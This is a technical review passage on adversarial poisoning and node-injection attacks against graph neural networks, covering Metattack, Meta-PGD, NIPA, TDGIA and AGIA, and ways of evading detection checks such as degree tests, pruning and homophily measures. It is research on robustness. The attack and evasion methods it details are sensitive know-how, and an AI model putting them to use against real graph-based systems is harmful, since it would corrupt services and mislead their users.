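Metattack uses almost the same linearised surrogate as Nettack, but keeps the softmax. It first trains the surrogate on the clean graph and uses it to predict the classes of the unlabelled nodes. Then, for each change the budget allows, it trains the surrogate on the current graph for 100 steps from fresh random weights, and differentiates through all 100 steps to get a meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.

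The score of a pair is its meta-gradient times $(1 - 2a_{uv})$. This factor is +1 for an absent link, which the attacker can only add, and −1 for an existing link, which the attacker can only remove. Metattack flips the highest-scoring pair whose flip removes no node's last link and changes the distribution of links per node only slightly. In a test on Citeseer, dropping the limit on changes to the distribution hardly made the attack stronger.

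On Cora-ML, which has 7,981 links in this experiment, a 5% budget means about 400 rounds and 40,000 training steps. Memory is a tighter limit than running time, because the attack stores a gradient for every pair of nodes and the weights from every training step. Zügner and Günnemann estimate that an ordinary graphics card can handle at most roughly 20,000 nodes.

They also tested two cheaper approximations. The first-order version trains the surrogate and then takes the ordinary gradient at the final weights, which drops the second term of the meta-gradient altogether. The other version adds up ordinary gradients over the course of training:

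$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\lambda\,\nabla_A \mathcal{L}_{train}(\tilde\theta_t, A) + (1-\lambda)\,\nabla_A \mathcal{L}_{self}(\tilde\theta_t, A)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{self}$ is the loss against the guessed labels, $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses, and the tilde marks weights treated as constants. The sum favours links that raise the loss at many stages of training. It needs no second derivatives or stored history of weights, but it leaves out how a different graph would have changed the weights. The method saves memory more than time, since it still computes a gradient for every pair at every step.

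### Results with 5% of the links changed

Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes, ran each attack on five random splits, and trained each victim model ten times on every poisoned graph. The table gives the GCN's error rate on the unlabelled nodes, in per cent.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| First-order gradient | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
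| Summed gradients, training loss | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| Summed gradients, both losses | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Metattack, training loss | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Metattack, guessed labels | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Metattack, true labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

DICE, short for "delete internally, connect externally", uses the true labels of all nodes to remove random links within classes and add random links between them. The first-order gradient did less damage than DICE on all three graphs.

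Hiding the test labels from the attacker did little to protect the model. On Cora-ML, Metattack did more damage with guessed labels than with the true ones. On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a logistic regression that ignored the links and used only the words in each paper.

The damage depended heavily on the size of the budget. Changing 1% of the links raised the error only to 17.0% on Cora-ML and 29.2% on Citeseer, while changing 10% raised it to 34.5% and 38.6%. A strict limit on changes therefore prevented most of the damage on these two graphs, but on the third, PolBlogs, the 1% budget still raised the error from 6.4% to 11.4%.

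A poisoning attacker could do more damage than these figures show. When Zügner and Günnemann let the attack change words as well as links on Citeseer, with the same total budget of 10%, the error was slightly lower, at 37.2%. The best possible attack could not get weaker with more options, since it could ignore the new ones, so the greedy search is evidently missing better solutions.

The poisoned graphs also raised the error of models other than the surrogate, but unevenly. Column Network's error on Cora-ML rose from 17.3% to 20.3%, a much smaller increase than the GCN's. DeepWalk's error on PolBlogs rose from 5.3% to 59.0%, which is worse than random guessing because the dataset has only two classes. On Citeseer, Metattack barely changed DeepWalk's error (34.8% to 34.6%), while DICE raised it to 39.1%.

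### Where the damage lies

Poisoning could reduce accuracy by leaving bad links around the test nodes or by corrupting the weights the model learns. To separate the two effects, Zügner and Günnemann trained one set of weights on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version with 25% of its links modified, then swapped them. The clean weights scored 0.85 accuracy on the clean graph and 0.83 on the poisoned one, while the poisoned weights scored only 0.52 on the clean graph.

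The attack therefore does its damage mainly during training. An owner who discovers it and restores the original links would recover little without retraining the model. Tests on a model trained beforehand would also miss most of the damage, because the poisoned graph barely harms such a model. This swap used one dataset and a very large budget, but *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* also found that attacks built on meta-gradients were poorly suited to evasion.

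About 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were insertions. As expected, most changes lowered homophily, with 71.4% adding links between classes and 15.3% removing links within a class. The rest raised it, with 9.4% adding links within a class and 3.9% removing links between classes. DICE makes only changes that lower homophily and did far less damage, so lowering homophily cannot fully explain the damage Metattack did.

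Zügner and Günnemann found few other signs that distinguished the added links from the originals. The added links were slightly more likely to join nodes that had few links and were far apart. It remained unclear why they were so harmful, and defenders had little basis for filtering them out. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) later reported that meta-gradient attacks spread their changes unevenly between labelled and unlabelled nodes. Some imbalance is expected because the training loss counts only the labelled nodes.

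### Meta-PGD

Like other greedy attacks, Metattack never takes back a flip. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* introduced Meta-PGD, which combines the meta-gradient with the fractional links of the PGD attack. It holds a matrix $P$ of partial changes to the links. In each round it trains a model on $A + P$, differentiates through that training, and moves all of $P$ a small step in the direction that raises the attacker's loss:

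$$P \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\Big(P + \eta\,\nabla_P\,\mathcal{L}_{atk}\big(f_{\theta_T(A+P)}(A + P, X)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $\Pi_\Delta$ is the budget projection from PGD. A link that gained weight early can lose it later. The final sampling of real graphs works as in PGD, with 100 draws. The search sometimes got stuck when it started from $P = 0$, so the experimenters could instead start it from changes found by an attack on another model.

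Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, though not in every case. Metattack was nearly always weaker when the model inside it trained with Adam than with plain gradient descent. Adam adapts the step size for each weight. With Adam, Metattack did less damage than computing an evasion attack and training the victim on the resulting graph. When Metattack fails, the cause may therefore be its settings more than the robustness of the model under test.

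An evasion attack reused in this way tailors its changes to one trained model, so they may fail on a model that starts from different random weights. Training several models with different starting weights, and attacking a randomly chosen one at each step, largely removed the problem.

### Cost, scale and transfer

Differentiating through fewer training steps reduces the computing resources needed. With ten steps instead of 100, Metattack raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML to 29.7%, more than the full version did, but on PolBlogs it reached only 17.4%. The number of node pairs remains a problem. On PubMed, Zügner and Günnemann used summed gradients over 30 steps, and a 5% budget raised the GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%, compared with 15.3% for DICE. For the much larger arXiv graph, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* trained the victim on changes from a PR-BCD evasion attack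 instead of using meta-gradients.

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients. The search keeps a population of candidate attacks, recombines the best ones and adds random changes. Its memory use grows with the number of changed links instead of the number of node pairs, and it lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. The paper tests it only on trained models, where scoring a candidate takes one run of the model. In a poisoning attack, every candidate would need its own training run, so the search would save memory but take much longer.

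A simpler approach seems to be enough for attacks on single nodes. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) computed one link change per target and measured the GCN's error on the targets before and after retraining. On Cora, all seven attack methods did better after retraining. Nettack's success rate rose from 29.6% to 33.5%, and PR-BCD's from 32.1% to 32.8%. Retraining on the changed graph clearly did not undo the damage, though part of the rise may be chance. The targets were all nodes that the first model classified correctly, some of them only just, and a retrained model would get a few of those wrong without any attack.

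Transfer to newer models is harder to judge. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) let Metattack change up to 20% of the links, then trained GNNs whose node features came from language models instead of word counts. On PubMed, a GCN with ordinary features had 74.1% accuracy after the attack, and one with features from TAPE, which adds explanations written by GPT-3.5, had 84.9%. But on Cora, a GCN with features from ModernBERT was slightly less accurate than one with ordinary features.

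The choice of GNN also mattered. With ordinary features on PubMed, the GCN lost 14.0% of its clean accuracy and GraphSAGE lost 6.1%. Ma and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE does better because it keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbours'.

None of these poisoned graphs was designed for the model trained on it, so the results show resistance to transferred attacks. Even the ordinary GCN kept 74.6% accuracy on Cora, down from about 81%, after the attacker changed a fifth of the links. In the original experiments on Cora-ML, changing a tenth of the links lowered the GCN's accuracy by 18 percentage points. The two studies used different citation graphs and training settings, and neither study explains the gap. Ngo and colleagues found that how the victim model was trained could completely distort comparisons between attacks, so the smaller loss should not be taken as evidence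 of safety.

The method has spread beyond node classification. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses meta-gradients to corrupt the training graph of a model that predicts missing links. Provable defences are less developed. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the guarantee in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* as the first effective one for node classification against both poisoned links and poisoned labels.

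### An attacker who sees only part of the graph

An attacker using Metattack normally has access to the whole graph, all the features and the victim's training labels. That access is plausible for a citation graph, since anyone can look up citations. But Ma and colleagues note that friendship links on a social network are often private, while usernames and profile texts are easy to collect.

Zügner and Günnemann also tested an attacker who knew only 30% of the Cora-ML graph. They started with the labelled nodes, added randomly chosen neighbours until they had 30% of the nodes, computed the attack on that part, and copied the changes into the full graph before training. With 10% changes, the GCN's error rose from 16.6% to 21.2%. This was about a quarter of the increase caused by an attacker who knew the full graph, who raised the error to 34.5% with the same budget.

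That is a substantial reduction, but the attacker in this test still had every labelled node. Those are probably the most useful nodes to know about, since the attack works through training, and an attacker missing some of them might do worse. The attack might have done better if it had tried to fill in the missing links, which Ma and colleagues propose guessing from the similarity of the nodes' texts.

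Write access may limit an attacker more than knowledge does. A 5% attack on Cora-ML changes about 400 links, and on a real citation network most of them would belong to papers that other people wrote. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) objects more generally that editing existing parts of a graph requires permission and that such widespread changes can easily set off alarms. Someone who controls the stored dataset could make the changes, but an ordinary user could not. *Trust-But-Verify* (2026) assumes a far weaker poisoner, who cannot see genuine users' raw features, labels or exact neighbours and can only add fake nodes.

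## Adding fake nodes

In a node injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes to a graph and leaves the existing nodes and links alone. An attacker who can't change the links between other people's accounts can often still open a new account. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that to change a link between two genuine Facebook members, an attacker must break into their accounts or the database, or persuade the members to change it. *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) notes that in citation networks, a published paper's citations are hard to change, but anyone can publish a new paper that cites it.

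Fake nodes are easier to connect to real ones when links don't need approval. A new paper can cite any older paper without permission, but a Facebook member has to accept a friend request. The attack also requires a model that passes information along links in both directions, as the GCN does. If a model used only the papers each paper cites, a fake paper could not affect the older papers it cited.

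### The enlarged graph

If the attacker adds $M$ nodes to a graph of $N$ nodes, the two matrices become

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ B^{\top} & O \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{new} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The $N \times M$ table $B$ records links between old and new nodes, $O$ records links among the new nodes, and $X_{new}$ holds the new nodes' features. $A$ and $X$ do not change, but each link in $B$ raises an old node's link count, so the GCN gives less weight to that node's original neighbours.

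Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, limit the number of new nodes, the number of links $d_w$ of each new node $w$, and the range of its features:

$$M \le \Delta, \qquad 1 \le d_w \le b, \qquad x_{min} \le [X_{new}]_{wi} \le x_{max}.$$

Here $x_{min}$ and $x_{max}$ are the smallest and largest entries in $X$. This limit is loose because a fake node could take an extreme value in every feature at once, even if no real node does.

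The attacker has to decide where to connect each new node and which features to give it. The choice of links is discrete, but once the links are fixed, the attacker can optimize continuous features with ordinary gradient steps. Many attacks therefore make the two choices separately, which may leave them poorly coordinated, according to *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*. The attack in that paper always links the fake node to its target, and a learned policy picks any further links the budget allows.

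### NIPA

NIPA, an attack by Sun and colleagues, poisons the training data by adding fake nodes with labels the attacker chooses. The goal is to lower accuracy on all unlabelled nodes.

At each step, NIPA adds one link and sets one label. With 281 fake nodes in Cora-ML, there are about 6.1 million combinations of a fake node, a node to link it to and a label. NIPA chooses these three in turn, so it only has to estimate the rewards of about 3,400 options. Like RL-S2V, it learns to estimate these rewards, but it uses a separate network for each choice and receives a reward after every step. The reward is +1 if a simulated classifier, trained on the changed graph, has become less accurate on a validation set, and −1 otherwise.

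NIPA gives each fake node the average features of the real nodes plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, rather than optimising the features. Sun and colleagues consider the result similar to real features. But in datasets like Cora, where each feature is 0 or 1 depending on whether a paper contains a word, this noise would produce values that no real paper has, so a simple validity check could remove the fake nodes.

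On the clean Cora-ML graph, a GCN had 85.4% accuracy. When the number of fake nodes was 1% of the number of real ones, random links and labels lowered the accuracy to 84.0% and NIPA lowered it to 79.0%. At 10%, random links and labels lowered it to 75.6% and NIPA to 69.8%. Random fake nodes therefore produced 63% of NIPA's accuracy drop at 10% but only 22% at 1%, so the learned search mattered proportionally more when fewer nodes were added.

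The fake nodes had about as many links on average as real ones, so the 10% budget added about 1,600 links, a fifth of the original total. Metattack reduced accuracy on the same graph to 65.5% by changing half as many links, although the two experiments used different training set-ups.

A version of NIPA with random labels left the accuracy at 72.1%, so choosing the labels lowered it by only about two more points. Both versions work only if the model's owner trains on the fake nodes' labels. That is plausible where users declare their own category, but not where staff assign the labels.

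### TDGIA

Zou and colleagues' attack, TDGIA, grew out of a contest at KDD-CUP 2020, a data-mining competition. Contestants could add up to 500 nodes, with at most 100 links each, to a citation network of 659,574 papers. They attacked already trained models that they could not see. Most of the top attacks cut the accuracy of an undefended GCN from 68.4% to below 35%, but could hardly lower the weighted accuracy of the 12 best defences by more than four points.

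TDGIA first looks for weakly connected targets. It gives each target $v$ a score based on its number of links $d_v$ and the cap $b$ on a fake node's links:

$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{d_v\, b}} + \frac{k_2}{d_v}.$$

The first term is roughly the weight a GCN would give the fake neighbour, and the second is the neighbour's weight in a plain average. With $b = 100$, $k_1 = 0.9$ and $k_2 = 0.1$, a target with two links scores 0.114 and one with twenty scores 0.025. TDGIA also prioritises targets that the surrogate model still classifies with high confidence, so it does not waste links on nodes whose predicted class it has already changed.

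It then optimises the fake nodes' features. If $p_v$ is the surrogate's probability for the target's original class, pushing down the sum of $\ln p_v$ would have the same fault as maximising cross-entropy, because targets that are already misclassified would dominate the search. TDGIA instead minimises the average of

$$\max(r + \ln p_v,\, 0)^2,$$

which ignores a target once $p_v$ falls below $e^{-r}$. To keep features within range, it writes each one as the midpoint of the range plus half its width times $\sin(z)$, and optimises $z$. Simply cutting values off at the limit could leave a feature stuck there with no gradient. TDGIA adds the nodes in batches and repeats both steps for each batch.

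TDGIA lowered the weighted average accuracy of the 12 best defences from the contest from 68.6% to 60.5%, while the best contest entry lowered it to 64.9%. The average gives more weight to more robust models. Choosing targets by their links did almost twice as much damage as simpler ways of placing the links. On the arXiv graph, TDGIA lowered the weighted accuracy of seven models from 71.3% to 58.5%.

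The 500 fake nodes made up less than 0.1% of the contest graph, but they could add as many as 44,000 links, almost one for every test paper. The fixed cap on links per node gave defenders an easy pattern to look for, and most of the defences filtered out nodes with close to 100 links. Zou and colleagues avoided this by staying a little below the cap, at 88 links per node.

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

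Defenders in the contest saw the test nodes during training (a transductive setting), so they could memorise the genuine nodes and treat any others as fake. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) removed this shortcut by training models on a trusted graph without the test nodes. The attacker knows the graph but not the test labels, the model or its defence, and can query the model only a limited number of times. The benchmark covers attacks that edit links and attacks that inject nodes, on five graphs with 2,680 to 659,574 nodes.

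Zheng and colleagues also divided the test nodes into three groups by number of links, after dropping the 5% with the fewest and the 5% with the most. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the contest's citation network, with and without TDGIA. The graph attention network (GAT) is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Model | All test nodes, clean | All, attacked | Fewest links, clean | Fewest links, attacked | Most links, clean | Most links, attacked |
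|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 68.0 | 56.6 | 59.9 | 42.4 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| GAT, layer normalisation | 68.5 | 59.7 | 60.8 | 43.9 | 75.6 | 75.2 |
| GAT, adversarial training | 67.9 | 67.7 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 75.9 | 75.8 |

The attack barely affected the nodes with the most links, even on the undefended model. An average over all nodes would therefore understate how vulnerable the nodes with few links are, and on many websites these would include new users.

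Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard average and spread, helped only a little. Adversarial training, which exposes the model to attacks (here, injected nodes) while it learns, removed nearly all of the damage. However, TDGIA computed its fake nodes on a surrogate model, so the 0.2-point drop shows only that the model resists a transferred attack.

### Can injection do as much as editing links?

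Chen and colleagues proved that, on an undefended model, injection can do at least as much harm as editing. In their proof, wherever an editing attacker would link the target $u$ to a node $v$, the injector instead creates a node $w$ and links it to both.

With one layer of neighbour mixing, the required features are easy to work out. Let $d_u$ and $d_v$ be the original numbers of links plus one. A direct link adds $X_v/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$ to the target's features. The new node has two links, so its own count is three, and it adds $X_w/\sqrt{3(d_u+1)}$. The two are equal if

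$$X_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{d_v+1}}\; X_v.$$

If $v$ has ten links, $X_w$ is half of $X_v$. The factor is at most 1 when $v$ has at least one link, so the new features stay within the allowed range if that range includes zero. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to more layers, and match the effects of deleted links and edited features with a single new node attached to the target. The injector can then improve $X_w$ further, so the harm to the target is at least as great.

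The theorem assumes a fixed, linearised GNN, a graph with no isolated nodes, two attackers who both act optimally, and budgets that are small compared with the graph. The construction also needs continuous features, so it does not work with discrete ones, such as which words a paper contains.

The most questionable part of the theorem is that it counts new nodes in the injector's budget but changed links and features in the editor's. Each intermediate node brings two links, so if both budgets counted links, the replacement would use twice as much budget as the original edit. The gap is larger in the experiments. On Cora, 60 fake nodes with up to 20 links each came to 2.2% of the nodes but 23% of the links.

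### Why the fake nodes are easy to remove

Optimising the new node's features makes it less like its target. Suppose the target has features $(1, 0)$, and the model predicts its class from the first feature minus the second. The editor would link it to a node with features $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.6, on a scale from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The injector's node starts with a scaled copy of the same features, which points the same way and so has the same similarity to the target. The attack then lowers the first feature and raises the second until they reach their limits at $(-1, 1)$, where the similarity is −0.71. A defender who deletes links with a similarity below 0.1 would remove the injected node's link but keep the editor's.

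According to a second theorem, an injection attack built this way does no more harm against such a pruning defence than the editing attack it came from. This result relies on the first theorem's assumptions and several more. The editor only adds links, and the injector optimises features by projected gradient descent on a linearised surrogate trained with at least one node from each class. The defender deletes every link whose similarity is no higher than the lowest similarity between linked nodes in the clean graph. The last assumption is that a node's features depend only on its class, which is very strong because a model could then classify every node perfectly without using any links.

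The experiments showed the same effect on real features. Under the TDGIA attack, the best plain pruning model on Cora reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 85.7% on the clean graph. The pruning models tested included GNNGuard, an existing defence that reduces or removes the influence of dissimilar neighbours.

### Making fake nodes resemble their neighbours

To get past pruning, Chen and colleagues changed the attacker's goal. Their harmonious adversarial objective is

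$$\min \;\; \mathcal{L}_{atk} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{w} h_w, \qquad h_w = \mathrm{sim}\Big(X_w,\; \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(w)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_w}}\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{atk}$ is a loss that falls as the model makes more mistakes, and $h_w$ is the similarity between a fake node and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much damage the attacker gives up to make fake nodes resemble their neighbours more closely. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary attack.

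Chen and colleagues tested the objective on six benchmarks with 38 models, 35 of which had defences. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora. AGIA, their own attack, uses gradients to choose links, and the TDGIA variant skips targets that the surrogate model already misclassifies.

| Attack | Best plain pruning model | Same, harmonious objective | Average of all models | Same, harmonious objective |
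|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | – | 84.7 | – |
| Random links, optimised features | 83.1 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 56.6 |
| TDGIA | 83.4 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 65.2 |
| TDGIA variant | 83.1 | 42.2 | 61.1 | 58.1 |
| AGIA | 83.4 | 47.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |

With the objective added, every attack in the table reduced the pruning models' accuracy to below 61.8%, the accuracy of a classifier that ignores links. Pruning had seemed robust because the attacks used against it weren't designed to look normal. Models that combined several defences did better, and the best kept at least 75% accuracy under each of these attacks. Across the six benchmarks, the objective lowered the average accuracy in 39 of 40 combinations of attack and test setting.

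These averages provide little information about undefended models. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the harmonious objective weakens attacks on such models, and Liu, Huang and colleagues measured the loss in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025). They added fake nodes equal to 5% of Cora and reported scores that appear to be relative to the model's results on the clean graph, with lower scores meaning a stronger attack. On undefended models, TDGIA scored 0.899 on its own and 0.929 with the harmonious objective. On pruning models, the objective strengthened the attack, lowering its score from 0.984 to 0.909.

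Their own attack, QUGIA, scored 0.815 on undefended models and 0.818 on pruning models, so it largely avoided the trade-off. It copies the target's features to the fake node, changes only a fixed number of them, each to its minimum or maximum, and links the node to the target and some of the target's neighbours. It queries the real model instead of a surrogate and learns from the predictions which features are worth changing. Each query needs a prediction on a graph that already contains the trial node, so on a live website the attacker would probably have to keep editing a real account. A limit on edits or queries might therefore stop QUGIA, but not an attack computed in advance on a surrogate.

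Another obstacle is that the attacker would have to write readable text. All of these methods set the fake node's features directly, but a website would compute them from a profile or post. If the features record which words occur, the attacker can change a few of them by adding or removing words, and may be able to fit the result into normal sentences. If a language model produces the features, a single number in them rarely corresponds to a particular word, so the attacker would have to search for text that produces a harmful set of features. The best features that gradient-based optimization finds may not match any text at all.

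## When a change to a graph goes unnoticed, and when it changes the right answer

A real adversarial attack must go unnoticed and leave the correct label unchanged. Meeting the first requirement does not guarantee the second. Fake nodes that resemble their neighbours can get past a filter, but they may also change the correct label. If an attacker links a physics paper to enough biology papers, biology may become the more likely topic, and a model that switches to biology has made no mistake. Researchers have mostly tested whether a change to a graph is noticeable and assumed that the correct label stays the same.

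Recent work still tends to blur the difference between changes that go unnoticed and changes that preserve the correct label. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) says that one of Nettack's plausibility tests maintains "semantic coherence", but the test only checks which words occur together. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) derives a guarantee of stealth from a limit on how much its attack can change homophily. That limit relates to whether a defender could detect the attack, but the correct label may still change.

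### Nettack's plausibility tests

Nettack's degree test compares the number of links per node before and after the attack. In many real networks, the share of nodes with $x$ links falls roughly in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$, a pattern called a power law. Let $D$ be the list of link counts $d_i$ for the $n$ nodes that have at least $d_{min}$ links. The test estimates the exponent as

$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{d_i \in D} \log\frac{d_i}{d_{min} - \tfrac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}.$$

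According to *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), where this approximation comes from, it is valid when $d_{min}$ is large. The test then computes a log-likelihood, which is higher when the power law fits the list better:

$$\ell(D) = n\log\alpha + n\,\alpha\log d_{min} - (\alpha + 1)\sum_{d_i \in D}\log d_i.$$

The 2018 conference paper had a plus sign before the last term, which Zügner and colleagues have since corrected to a minus.

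Finally, the test checks whether two separate power laws fit the original list $D_G$ and the changed list $D_{G'}$ much better than one shared law fits both:

$$\Lambda = 2\big[\ell(D_G) + \ell(D_{G'})\big] - 2\,\ell(D_G \cup D_{G'}).$$

Bessi proposed this statistic in *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions* (2015). If both lists are large random samples from the same power law, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A conventional test would flag a difference when $\Lambda$ exceeds 3.84, which happens by chance for 5% of such pairs. Nettack accepts a link flip only if $\Lambda$ stays below 0.004, a value such pairs would exceed 95% of the time. Zügner and colleagues chose this limit to imitate a very suspicious defender.

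The limit is less strict than it sounds because the changed graph is the old graph with a few links flipped, rather than a new random sample. Nearly all its link counts are therefore the same as before, and $\Lambda$ starts at zero.

Nettack's other test concerns words. Removing a word from a paper is always allowed, because it creates no new combinations. To decide whether the attacker may add word $i$ to node $u$, whose original words form the set $S_u$, the test computes

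$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{c_j}.$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ appear together in at least one paper, and $c_j$ is the number of different words that appear with $j$. The addition passes if the result is more than half the value for a word that appears with every word in $S_u$.

Suppose a paper contains three words, which appear with 20, 100 and 1,000 other words. Leaving out the common factor of one third, the maximum score is $0.05 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.061$, and a new word must score more than half of that, 0.0305, to pass. A word that appears only with the rarest of the three scores 0.05 and passes, while one that appears only with the other two scores 0.011 and fails, because sharing papers with common words is weak evidence that it belongs.

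For papers on neural networks, Nettack chose words such as "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference" under this test, and words such as "david" and "averages" without it. The words that passed the test are less conspicuous, but they also suit another class in the dataset, probabilistic models. A paper with enough of them might belong in that class, so a test that makes an attack harder to notice can also make the attack more likely to change the right answer.

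### Getting past the tests

An attacker can evade the degree test by replacing any two links, $i$–$j$ and $u$–$v$, with $i$–$v$ and $u$–$j$. All four nodes keep the same number of links, so $\Lambda$ stays at zero. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, point out that repeated random swaps can rewire a whole graph this way. If the attacker always pairs a link inside one class with a link inside another, each swap produces two links between classes, and a homophilic graph eventually becomes one where most links join different classes.

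Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker can evade four such checks. Two compare links per node, one compares how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, and one compares homophily. They used the PGD attack to propose four times as many links as the budget allowed, then added the ones that raised the check's score least. On Cora, this lowered the scores by 64% to 100%, while the attack's effect on accuracy shrank by at most two percentage points. With links chosen this way, none of the checks gave a statistically significant result until the attacker had increased the number of links by more than 10%.

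Homophily checks catch node injection attacks that don't try to preserve homophily, which is why Chen and colleagues designed theirs to preserve it. The checks are less useful against other attacks, including some that add nodes. When Foth and colleagues attacked graph transformers by adding real users from other graphs, they found no marked shift towards lower homophily.

Jo and colleagues proposed a learned check instead. It trains on the attacked graph, using existing links as positive examples and random unlinked pairs as negative ones, and drops the least plausible links during training. After Metattack had changed 10% of Cora's links, the check ranked a genuine link above an added one about 89% of the time, compared with 55% for a model based on link counts. Metattack's links are therefore easier to detect than Zügner and Günnemann's original analysis suggested. The learned check was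 harder to evade than the older ones, but like them it measures only whether a change is noticeable.

### Defining the right answer

To decide whether a change alters the correct label, Gosch and colleagues compare the model $f$ with a reference classifier $g$, whose answer counts as correct. A changed graph $G'$ is adversarial for $f$ at node $v$ if

$$f(G)_v = g(G)_v, \qquad g(G')_v = g(G)_v, \qquad f(G')_v \ne g(G)_v.$$

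The model was right on the original graph, the right answer has not changed, and the model's answer has. Over-robustness is the opposite error, in which the right answer changes and the model keeps the old one:

$$f(G)_v = g(G)_v, \qquad g(G')_v \ne g(G)_v, \qquad f(G')_v = g(G)_v.$$

With two classes, a model that was right on the original graph can do one of four things:

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
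|---|---|---|
| Right answer unchanged | correct | adversarial example |
| Right answer changed | over-robust example | correct |

An ordinary robustness test doesn't check whether a change to the graph also changes the right answer. It gives a model a higher score for keeping its answer and a lower one for changing it. A model that gives every node the same label would therefore get a perfect score, even though it is over-robust on any node it labelled correctly before the right answer changed.

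### A graph whose best classifier is known

The definitions need a reference classifier, which Gosch and colleagues obtained by generating the graphs themselves. They used a contextual stochastic block model, which assigns each node one of two classes with equal probability and draws its features from a bell-shaped distribution centred on a different point for each class. The model then links each pair of nodes with probability $p$ if their classes match and $q$ if they differ.

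Because these probabilities are known, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each class for any node. The Bayes classifier picks the more likely class, and no other classifier has a lower expected error. It still makes mistakes, because a node can by chance have features and links typical of the other class. The "right answer" here is the more likely class given the graph, which may differ from the class the node was assigned.

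The calculation is simplest with log-odds, the logarithm of one class's probability divided by the other's. If a node has $s$ neighbours from its original class and $c$ from the other class, its log-odds in favour of the original class are approximately

$$\log\frac{P(x \mid \text{original class})}{P(x \mid \text{other class})} + (s - c)\log\frac{p}{q},$$

where $x$ stands for the node's features. Suppose links within a class are four times as likely as links between classes, so each neighbour counts for $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. A node has two neighbours from its own class, and its features add 0.5. The log-odds are $0.5 + 2 \times 1.39 \approx 3.3$, which is a 96% probability for the original class.

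Two added links to nodes in the other class cancel the effect of the two original neighbours and leave log-odds of 0.5, so the original class is still more likely. A third lowers the log-odds to about −0.9 and the probability of the original class to 29%. The right answer has now changed, and a model that still predicts the original class is over-robust. Nettack's usual budget would allow four changes to this node.

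Deleting a link between nodes of the same class has the same effect as adding one between nodes of different classes. Gosch and colleagues proved that no other kind of link change alters the Bayes classifier's answer in fewer changes.

The example assumes that the neighbours' labels are known and that the two classes are equally common. It also ignores missing links, although not being linked to a member of a class is slight evidence against belonging to it. In the experiments, $p$ was 0.63% and $q$ was 0.15%, so each missing link shifted the log-odds by only about 0.005. These shifts almost cancel in a graph of 1,000 nodes split evenly between the classes, but they would add up to about 0.2 with a split of 520 to 480.

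### How often standard budgets change the right answer

Gosch and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes with about as many links per node as Cora, roughly 3.2 to nodes of the same class and 0.7 to nodes of the other class. They added new test nodes one at a time and linked each to nodes of the other class until the budget ran out. The table shows the percentage of test nodes whose right answer changed. The class distance is the gap between the centres of the two classes, in standard deviations. A larger gap makes the features more informative.

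| Added links | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| As many as the node had | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
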